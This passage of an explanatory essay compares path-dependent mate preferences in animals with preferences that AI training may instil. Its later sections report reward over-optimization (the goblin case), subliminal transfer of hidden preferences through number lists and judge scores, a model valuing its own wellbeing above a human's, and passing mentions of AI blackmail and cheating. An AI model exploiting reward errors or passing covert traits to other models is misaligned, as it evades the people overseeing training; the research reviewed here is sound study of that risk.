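Such experiments could show whether the lantern finches' preference is informative, but not whether it is path-dependent. The ideal test, on twenty similar islands, would take thousands of years, so biologists have simulated it, tried shorter versions with flies and fish, and looked for the same preferences in unrelated species.

### Twenty identical islands

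In the stable version of Lande's model, populations that start close together stay close together. But the model leaves out chance. In a real population, some birds leave more young than others through luck alone, so the average preference shifts slightly at random each generation, which is called genetic drift. On the line of equilibria, no preference is better than another, so selection doesn't reverse these shifts and they add up.

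Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues (2009), in *Drift promotes speciation by sexual selection*, simulated this process with 10,000 pairs of identical populations. Each population started with the ornament at its best size for survival and evolved separately for up to 10,000 generations. They repeated the simulation for 324 combinations of population size, genetics and strength of selection. They counted a pair as substantially isolated when females would accept males of the other population less than 20 percent of the time, assuming they always accepted males of their own.

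The table gives the percentage of pairs that reached this point in two sets of runs, which differed only in how sharply females discriminated between males. Population size here means roughly the number of breeding animals.

| Population size | Choosy females, 1,000 generations | Choosy females, 10,000 generations | Less choosy females, 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9% | 59% | 9% |
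| 1,000 | 2% | 46% | 2% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

In the most favourable case, 11 percent of pairs of populations with 1,000 animals each were isolated after 1,000 generations, and 64 percent after 10,000. Some pairs drifted apart and later drifted together again. Jerry Coyne and Allen Orr argued in 2004 that drift separates preferences too slowly to matter. The simulations support them for large populations, but not for populations of 500 to 1,000, a size that Uyeda and colleagues consider common among vertebrates.

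The simulations assumed genetic correlations between ornament and preference of 0.6 to 0.9, well above most of the estimates from real animals. Lande's formula for drift shows how much this matters. After *t* generations, the variance in the average ornament among populations of size *N* is about

*H*(1 − *r*²)*t* / (*N*(*a* − *B*/*G*)²)

where *r* is the genetic correlation, *a* is the slope of the line of equilibria, and the other letters have their earlier meanings. With the settings behind the choosy columns of the table, lowering the correlation from 0.7 to 0.2 makes divergence about 2.7 times slower. It does not stop it, because preferences drift even if they have no genetic link to the ornament.

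For the stable finch population, *H* = 4, *r* = 0.2, *a* = 1.25 and *B*/*G* = 0.4. If each island has 1,000 breeding birds and starts with the patch width that is best for survival, after 1,000 generations about two-thirds of the islands will have average patches within 2.3 mm of that width. After 10,000 generations, about two-thirds will be within 7.3 mm.

These figures assume that choosing a mate doesn't reduce the chooser's fitness. If it does, the line shrinks to a single point, but drift keeps scattering populations around it. In one simulation by Uyeda and colleagues with 1,000 animals and a very small fitness loss, average ornaments differed between populations by nearly six times the standard deviation among males within a population. In the earlier finch example, the mild fitness loss would hold most islands within about 1 mm of the best width. A loss one-tenth as large would hold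 them within about 3 mm. The islands would still differ at any given time, but the differences would no longer depend on where each island started.

### Populations that never settle

Populations can also differ because they are at different stages of the same cycle. Mead and Arnold describe endless cycles in models with Fisher's process alone, models with good genes, and models in which males gain matings at the females' expense. In all three, natural selection favours intermediate values of both ornament and preference. Andrew Pomiankowski and Yoh Iwasa found endless cycling in a 1998 model with several ornaments. Predators can cause cycles too, according to *Predation drives complex eco-evolutionary dynamics in sexually selected traits* (2023), because the danger of a showy display depends on the number of predators, which the displays in turn affect.

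A biologist who made a single visit to each of two islands where preferences cycle might find wide patches on one and narrow patches on the other, and wrongly conclude that chance had fixed different preferences. Mead and Arnold therefore recommend following populations over time. They suggest that cycles might explain the great variety of ornaments among newts, jumping spiders and birds that display on leks.

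In *Evolutionary wanderlust*, Miller and Todd (1993) simulated populations that followed no regular path. Each population had 100 individuals with two traits, which can be pictured as a position on a map. An individual acting as the mother preferred a mate some distance from her own parent's position, in a direction set by her genes. Mothers whose preferences pointed to an empty part of the map found no mates, so preferences and male traits evolved towards each other.

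With no natural selection, the population moved steadily north-east for many generations because its initial preferences pointed that way. The preferences then drifted to the north and later to the west, and the population turned with them. Miller and Todd next added natural selection that favoured the south-west corner. A population whose preferences at first pointed the opposite way still reached that corner within about 200 generations and stayed for many more. But by generation 378 its preferences pointed in all directions, and by generation 450 it had moved well to the north. Another population, whose preferences at first pointed towards the corner, arrived within 50 generations but also left later.

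Some of this continual change comes from the simulations' design. Miller and Todd set a minimum distance between the parent's position and the ideal mate, so no population could evolve to prefer the males it already had. Drift is also strong in a population of only 100, and each offspring carried an average of 1.2 new mutations, given about 120 bits of genetic code and a mutation rate of 1 percent per bit. The simulations show that natural selection need not keep a preference fixed, but they do not reliably show how often preferences change in real populations.

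### Why ornaments are rarely small

In all these models, evolution is as likely to shrink an ornament as to enlarge it, so half of the drifting islands should end up with patches narrower than is best for survival. In nature, the two outcomes are far less evenly split.

*Signaling efficacy drives the evolution of larger sexual ornaments by sexual selection* (Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski, 2013) surveyed 148 articles on mate preferences in 97 species. Many ornaments, such as courtship dances, cannot be reduced below the best amount for survival because that amount is none. But fins, tails and wings can be too small as well as too large. In 34 of the 40 species with preferences about body parts, females clearly preferred enlarged ones.

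At least five of the 34 enlargements involved parts that females lack, such as the snoods of wild turkeys. Excluding those five leaves 29 enlargements and 6 reductions. If enlargement and reduction were equally likely, a result at least this lopsided in favour of enlargement would occur about once in 17,000 surveys. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because related species are not independent and biologists may overlook small ornaments. The six reductions were also doubtful. For example, female golden-headed cisticolas seem to prefer males with short tails, but they may be choosing skilful fliers, since a shorter tail improves a male's flight.

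Tazzyman and his co-authors added three possible explanations to a model of Fisher's process, one at a time:

- **Preferring small ornaments costs females more.** Preferences for small ornaments then disappeared faster, but evolution could still start in either direction.
- **Small ornaments harm males more.** This prevented runaway towards small ornaments while allowing it towards large ones, but only for a limited range of costs.
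- **Large ornaments are better signals.** If each further increase in size had a greater effect on a male's attractiveness, runaway was possible only towards larger ornaments.

Tazzyman and colleagues favour the third explanation, since females can see a large ornament from further away and against a busier background. But an ornament that is easier to detect is not always easier to compare. To female túngara frogs, for example, an extra chuck matters less the more chucks a call already has, which is the opposite of what the model assumes. Tazzyman and colleagues accept that biologists still need to measure how an ornament's effect changes with its size.

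The explanation also works less well when ornaments reveal quality. In *The handicap process favors exaggerated, rather than reduced, sexual ornaments* (2014), the same three biologists found that ornaments were still equally likely to become larger or smaller, although enlarged ones evolved further from the best size for survival. That would help explain why the ornaments people notice are large, but not why small ones are so rare.

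### Repeating evolution with flies and guppies

Laboratory populations of flies come closest to the twenty islands. *Evolution of divergent female mating preference in response to experimental sexual selection* (Debelle, Ritchie and Snook, 2014) describes an experiment on eight lines of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, all founded from one wild population. In four lines, each female lived with one male, and in the other four, each female lived with six males, who had to compete for her. A male courts by vibrating his wing to produce a series of pulses, and in the competitive lines the gaps between pulses became consistently shorter.

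After about 130 generations, the team tested whether the females' preferences had changed too. They clipped males' wings so the males could hardly sing, then played one of four artificial songs while the flies courted. The 36-millisecond song resembled that of males from the competitive lines, and the 39.5-millisecond song resembled that of males from the monogamous lines.

| Gap between pulses | Females from competitive lines that mated | Females from monogamous lines that mated |
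|---|---|---|
| 33 ms | 68.7% | 53.6% |
| 36 ms | 80.5% | 62.9% |
| 39.5 ms | 56.8% | 81.3% |
| 52 ms | 59.7% | 76.3% |

Females mated most readily to the kind of song their own lines' males produced, while females from the original population accepted all four songs fairly readily. Nobody had selected flies for song or preference, so the two had evolved together. The song also changed in the same direction each time, which suggests that similar mating conditions can produce similar results. But the table averages over four lines, which could hide differences between lines kept in the same conditions.

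*Divergent Selection and the Evolution of Signal Traits and Mating Preferences* (Rundle, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment on another fly, *Drosophila serrata*, that allowed for such differences. The team founded 12 populations from one laboratory stock and raised four on yeast, four on rice and four on corn. These flies choose mates partly by the waxy compounds on their bodies. More than 1,250 mating trials showed that preferences for these compounds had diverged among the populations. Food accounted for at least 17 percent of the divergence, but its effect on simple preferences for more or less of a compound fell just short of statistical significance.

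The rest of the divergence arose among populations on the same food. If all of it were real, it would be strong evidence of path dependence, but the team measured each population's preferences only once, so they could not separate drift from measurement error. Rundle and colleagues think drift almost certainly caused some of it. The preferences also did not simply follow the ornaments. The compound for which simple preferences changed most between foods was the only one that showed no sign of having adapted to the food.

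Female mating behaviour also diverged in a larger experiment, which divided one stock of *D. melanogaster* into 20 populations and kept ten on food with ethanol and ten on food with cadmium. *Remating and Sperm Competition in Replicate Populations of Drosophila melanogaster* reports some evidence that the rate at which females mated again differed both between the two foods and among populations on the same food. This result makes it more plausible that chance contributed to the divergence in *D. serrata*, although a remating rate is not a preference for an ornament.

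Guppies provide a version of the experiment in the wild. *Predictable adaptive trajectories of sexual coloration in the wild* (Kemp, Batistic and Reznick, 2018) describes guppies that researchers moved from Trinidad's Guanapo River, where they lived with many predators, to four streams with few predators and no other guppies. Fewer predators should allow males to become more colourful. Iridescent blue and green expanded, but orange did not change and black shrank. Colour evolved further in two of the streams, where the researchers had thinned the trees overhead to let in more light.

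Kemp and colleagues think the results support the view that evolution is predictable, but they also found that guppies in different river systems became colourful in different ways. They attribute this partly to the colours the fish started with. This is a kind of path dependence, but in the males' colours rather than the females' preferences. Females may have had the same taste in every stream, and males may have satisfied it with whichever colours they could most easily increase.

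### Differences between wild populations

The best natural evidence for path dependence would be closely related populations that live in the same conditions but prefer different ornaments. The *Laupala* crickets of Hawaii come close. Debelle and colleagues describe them as closely related species with clearly different mating signals and preferences but no apparent difference in ecology.

Even populations of one species can have opposite preferences. Tazzyman and colleagues cite house sparrows, whose females generally prefer males with large black throat patches but in some populations prefer small ones. Female eastern mosquitofish prefer males with more black spots in some populations and fewer in others. The swordtail *Xiphophorus birchmanni* has lost its sword, and its females now prefer swordless males.

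Different environments could explain many of these cases. *The role of ecological variation in driving divergence* notes that diet can affect how a sexual signal develops and that local conditions can limit how well it carries. In some sparrow populations, males with small throat patches might be the better mates. Females who adjust their preferences to local conditions would then differ between populations without any historical accident. In guppies, females may prefer whatever pattern is rare, so a single rule could produce different favourites in different streams. The crickets are harder to explain in these ways, but biologists may have missed an ecological difference that affects them.

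### Do humans like the sounds that animals like?

If mate preferences were wholly accidental, an unrelated species choosing between two signals should agree with them only half the time. James, Woolley and colleagues (2026) tested this on people in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*. They collected 110 pairs of courtship sounds from 16 species of insects, frogs, birds and mammals. Earlier experiments had shown which sound in each pair the animals preferred. In an online game, 4,196 people chose the sound they liked more in each pair they heard, giving 48,567 answers in total.

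| Pairs included | How often people agreed with the animals |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 54.0% |
| Pairs in which at least 67% of animals preferred one sound | 56.4% |
| Pairs in which at least 75% of animals preferred one sound | 59.5% |

The result for all pairs was on the border of statistical significance, and the other two results were significant. People answered 51 milliseconds faster on average when they agreed with the animals. Bird-watchers and others who could identify animals by ear agreed with the animals no more often than anyone else, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the result.

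Agreement of 56 percent is low partly because people are inconsistent. When they heard the same pair twice, they gave the same answer only 63 percent of the time. A person who picks one sound with probability *p* repeats the choice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which equals 0.63 when *p* is about 0.75. Even someone who knew people's tastes perfectly could therefore predict only about 75 percent of their answers. Agreement with the animals is about a quarter of the way from chance, 50 percent, to that limit.

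People and animals agreed most clearly about three kinds of sound. Both preferred calls with added trills, clicks or chucks; frog calls that researchers had lowered in pitch; and the ancestral chirps of crickets over recently evolved purrs. The agreement on pitch may be partly a coincidence, since people liked lower sounds throughout the experiment and other animals did not. No single acoustic feature predicted the choices of both people and animals.

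People significantly disagreed with the animals about one kind of sound, preferring the songs of male zebra finches raised without a tutor to those of males who had learned from one. Tamra Mendelson, a biologist who took no part in the study, cautions in Rott's *Humans and animals find the same sounds beautiful* (2026) that humans and animals often do not like similar things.

The people in this experiment were not choosing mates, and their tastes had not evolved together with the calls of frogs or crickets, so Fisher's process cannot explain the agreement. Similar biases in hearing can. James and colleagues favor this explanation and suggest that such biases come from shared ancestry or from similar solutions that evolved separately.

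### Direction and detail

The strongest evidence that evolution would repeat itself concerns the direction of a preference. In one survey of body parts that could evolve to be larger or smaller, females nearly always preferred larger ones. The survey also found that females of several birds, flies, spiders, frogs and fish preferred more frequent or more intense courtship. People and frogs both like calls with added sounds. A biologist who knew nothing about the finches on twenty islands could reasonably bet that most of them would prefer males that are easier to see or hear. Females rarely favour drab, quiet or shrunken males, which is evidence against the idea that preferences are unconstrained.

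The particular trait and pattern look much less repeatable. Guppies in different rivers evolved different colours, *Laupala* crickets differ in their signals, and flies on the same food seem to have evolved preferences for different mixtures of compounds. On some islands the finches might prefer a red throat, on others a long tail or a rapid song. This half of the conclusion is less certain because no experiment has yet separated chance from both environment and measurement error. Rundle and colleagues note that this would require measuring each replicate population's preferences several times.

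## Does AI training produce arbitrary preferences?

AI researchers can train the same system several times from the same start, or change one thing and train it again. Biologists can do the equivalent only with flies and a few other small animals. The AI experiments test whether anything in training works like a changing mate preference, and whether the resulting models have arbitrary preferences.

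### How a language model acquires preferences

Chatbots run on language models, whose training usually has four stages.

1. **Pretraining.** The model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. The result is called a base model.
2. **Finetuning on examples.** Developers train the base model on sample answers, which people or other models wrote.
3. **Building an evaluator.** People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people preferred. The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. Some developers use an existing model as the judge instead.
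4. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

If the evaluator stays fixed, the last stage has a definite end point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula:

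new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(*βr*) / *Z*

Here *r* is the answer's score, *β* is larger when the penalty is weaker, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model uses a goblin metaphor in 1 percent of its answers, and the evaluator mistakenly gives those answers 2 extra points. With *β* = 1, training raises the share to about 7 percent and stops there. If developers take the new model as the starting point and train again with the same evaluator, the share rises to 36 percent, and to 80 percent after a third round. The model exploits the mistake more in each round, which researchers call over-optimization, but the evaluator's bonus for the metaphor stays at 2 points.

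Runaway would need the bonus itself to grow as goblins became more common. AI development could meet this condition in three ways:

- **Retrained reward models.** Developers may retrain the reward model on the new model's answers. This corrects mistakes if people judge by a constant standard, but not if they get used to goblins or if a model supplies the judgments.
- **Models as judges.** A model may judge its own answers or those of close relatives. If developers keep replacing the judge with the latest version, training changes the judge too.
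- **Model text as training data.** In finetuning, the examples are the standard. When earlier models wrote the examples, the standard moves towards whatever those models tended to write.

An odd tendency in a model may therefore come from a feedback loop, a bias inherited from another model or its data, or a reward error. These tendencies may also differ in seriousness. A stylistic habit affects only how a model expresses itself, while a stable preference appears in its choices across many tasks and wordings. A final goal would also guide what the model plans and how hard it works.

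### The goblins

The goblin example is based on a real case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Staff later traced most of the mentions to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in all others.

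The cause was an error in a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that staff checked, the signal tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words. OpenAI applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which rewarded answers show the habit, developers reuse some of those answers as finetuning examples, and the next model shows it more readily. Staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the finetuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

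This resembles runaway selection more than a fixed reward error does, because the examples that set the standard changed along with the models. But OpenAI did not measure how much the loop contributed. It began training GPT-5.5 before staff found the faulty reward, so the reward itself may explain part of the increase. OpenAI also does not report that the reward's bias towards goblins grew over time. The company responded by removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data, much as a breeder might return to a written standard.

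*The Goblins Are the Paperclips*, a commentary on the episode, argues that it confirms the dynamic behind Bostrom's paperclip example. According to the commentary, narrow optimization pressure can spill over into unrelated behaviour without any strategic planning, because this requires only "reward signals and shared parameters". The episode supports the claim about spillover. But Bostrom's imagined AI makes plans to obtain paperclips, whereas the goblins were a stylistic habit, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a model planned to talk about them.

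### Biases that reward models inherit

A reward model is supposed to represent the people whose comparisons trained it, but Christian and colleagues found that it also keeps some values of the language model it started from. They studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma models. They used 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer.

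Llama-based reward models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while Gemma-based ones gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect a consistent preference. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Gemma-based model included five about relationships and none about achievement or freedom. The top ten for a Llama-based model included an average of 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement or freedom.

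To find the source of the gap, the team trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 or more human comparisons. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models trained by another team with a different method showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. The base models showed the same difference before any reward training.

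This inherited bias is fairly stable, but a reward model only gives scores and has no goals. A loop could form if developers built each new reward model from the latest model trained with the previous one. A bias towards "freedom" would then pass from reward model to trained model and back. In the experiments, however, human comparisons brought the two kinds of reward model closer together, an effect that works against such a loop. Whether the bias grew would depend on which effect was stronger in each round.

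### Preferences that pass through numbers and scores

A loop through AI judges is more likely if judges favour text from models like themselves. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, list this among the known weaknesses of AI judges, along with a preference for answers that resemble the judge's own training data. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports consistent and extreme self-preference, but it tested how models respond to their own identity, which they could favour without favouring their own prose.

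Models can also pass on preferences through text that seems unrelated to them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. For example, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" model on the lists. The student became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that this works only if teacher and student share a base model. The adjustments that help the student imitate the numbers also change responses that the training never tested, much as selection left Enquist and Arak's small networks with hidden preferences.

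The effect can be very strong yet nearly vanish when one line of the student's instructions changes, so the resulting preference is not always stable. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a teacher that favored wolves. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about animals. In one version, the student's instructions during training described it as ChatGPT. When the test used the same instructions, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers. When the instructions instead described it as Qwen, which it was, the figure fell to 0.9 percent.

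Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the training method. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common technique called LoRA, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. Cloud and colleagues had found strong, consistent effects with OpenAI's finetuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

The student does not always copy the teacher exactly. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found that preferences also transferred to similar colours. The student sometimes shifted more towards a related colour than towards the teacher's favourite. Most experiments also cannot show whether the student has acquired the teacher's preference or only a tendency to bring up the subject.

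A judge can pass a trait to a student without writing anything the student sees. In the experiment by Magistrali and colleagues, a neutral student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and a judge told to love a certain animal picked the best and worst lists. Students trained to imitate the judge's choices came to favour the animal more, and those trained on the reversed choices came to favour it less. In some cases a second round of training strengthened the effect.

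*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a more realistic arrangement, in which the student learned from the judge's full scores. Magistrali and colleagues had isolated the judge's bias by subtracting a neutral judge's scores. Kim and Choi estimate that this subtraction would remove 96 to 99.6 percent of the judge's influence in their own design. They ran 48 versions of the experiment with two small models, and the student clearly picked up the judge's preference in 17 of them. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7 percent, and in some cases the animal the student named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

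They also found that judges told to hate an animal mostly scored number lists in the same direction as judges told to love it. The scores depended mainly on the animal's name in the instructions, rather than the judge's attitude towards it. The method also worked for judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, so the risk is not limited to preferences about animals.

In both experiments the judge stayed the same, so the student inherited a bias, but there was no feedback loop, which would require the student to become the next judge. Even the stronger effect in the second round resembles repeated selection by a breeder with a fixed ideal. The effect's limit to related models matters because a company that uses one generation of its models to judge the next may be using closely related models.

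### Opinions that training exaggerates

If a model exaggerates an imbalance in its training data, and its answers then become the next model's training data, the imbalance can grow from one generation to the next. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether models exaggerate such imbalances. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans disagree, such as supporters of the two main parties, and trained three models on data in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

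On questions covered in training, every model leaned further towards the favoured group than its training data did. This exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The shift towards the favoured group was smaller on questions outside the training data.

A simplified example shows when exaggeration leads to runaway. Suppose people are evenly split between opinions A and B, but 55 percent of the first model's examples happen to support A. Each model squares the odds in its data, so a 55 to 45 split becomes roughly 60 to 40 in its answers.

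| Generation of model | Support for A if all examples come from the previous model | Support for A if 40% do and people write the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 69% | 58% |
| 3 | 83% | 56% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 54% |

Under this rule, a small imbalance grows only if more than half of the examples come from earlier models. With a smaller share, human text pulls each generation back towards an even split. This threshold plays the same role as the slope of the line of equilibria in Lande's model. When imbalances do grow, the outcome is path-dependent, so a first sample with 45 percent support for A would have led to almost no support for A.

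Liu and colleagues found two things that would make such a chain of generations harder to stop, though they did not run one. Smaller student models picked up a model's opinions from ordinary task data that contained no explicit opinion questions, so removing those questions would not be enough. The effects of earlier training could also persist through later training, depending on the method. Further finetuning on balanced examples removed an existing preference, but training the model directly on balanced pairs of chosen and rejected answers left most of it in place. The order of the training stages also mattered, so two models trained on the same data can end up with different opinions.

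Some of these opinions were hard to change. When the team tried to override models' answers at the time of use, they changed 58 percent of the answers from models that had been neutral after both their first and last stages of training, but only 2 percent from models that had favoured the Republican side at both points. These preferences were stable in at least this respect, and the models learned them from their data.

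### Are measured preferences goals?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences across a much wider range of subjects. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

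Some of the preferences were clearly unintended. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models picked the outcome they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time.

Such exchange rates depend heavily on the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, which answered either standalone questions or the same questions as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes held, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten lives for one into about four or 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rankings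 of countries changed most with the task and the smallest model's changed least, so more capable models do not necessarily have more fixed preferences.

A final goal should also affect how hard a model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured the preferences of seven models and predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

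| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| Model called "world-class", against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when asked to, and a promise of harm made their work worse, so they were not ignoring what the sponsor would fund. But the outcomes they said they preferred did not motivate them. A model might still have goals that affect other kinds of behaviour, such as its choices during a long task. The preferences these models stated are coherent, but they fail a basic test that a final goal should pass.

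### Would training reach the same preferences twice?

The closest AI equivalent of the twenty islands is a set of training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs and found language modelling largely stable across seeds. However, in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the models' predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and small ones never reconverged.

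These studies mainly concern how models predict text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examines something closer to preferences. The researchers finetuned each model with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". The biases varied somewhat between seeds, slightly more than abilities such as factual knowledge did. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same finetuning data.

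Three runs can reveal typical variation but easily miss rare outcomes. If one run in ten produced a very different preference, three runs would miss it 73 percent of the time.

Evaluators may vary more. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained on the same data. Their scores for the same answer had variances between 3 and 14, or standard deviations of roughly 2 to 4 points. Some of this variation may be harmless, because adding the same number to all of one model's scores does not change which answers training favours. But if two reward models rank answers differently, models trained against them might learn different things.

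Preferences also converge across models from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggested that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin et al., 2026) tested ten American and Chinese models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Each answer reflected one of ten values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. The rates at which models chose each value correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 between pairs of people.

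The contrast with people is partly an artefact, because each model's profile rests on thousands of answers while each person gave only about 110, and chance therefore lowers the correlations between people. Two models had also written the possible answers. Still, the average model correlated with the average person at 0.99, so the models seem to have converged on something close to the typical human pattern. Models do disagree strongly on some dilemmas, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that on these, models from the same company generally had similar priorities.

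Convergence is evidence against path dependence, at least for models that learn from similar text, but it is weaker evidence if models learn from each other's answers. Similarly, if finches fly between the islands, a preference can spread to all twenty even though each island would have developed a different one on its own. Convergence is also weak evidence about whether preferences are unconstrained, because the models had much the same data. When Liu and colleagues varied the data for a single model, its agreement with Democratic rather than Republican answers ranged from 0 to 99 percent. Models with the same design can therefore hold opposite opinions, although survey answers are very different from final goals.

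Yudkowsky and Soares compare the goals of future AIs to the peacock's tail. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the AI failures Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, are "distinctly human, not alien". This is a reasonable objection to the prediction that current training methods produce alien drives, and the match between average models and average people supports it. But as one commenter replied, preferences need not be alien to be dangerous. If GPT-4o learned from human writing to value some nationalities above others, it acquired a human preference that its developers did not intend.
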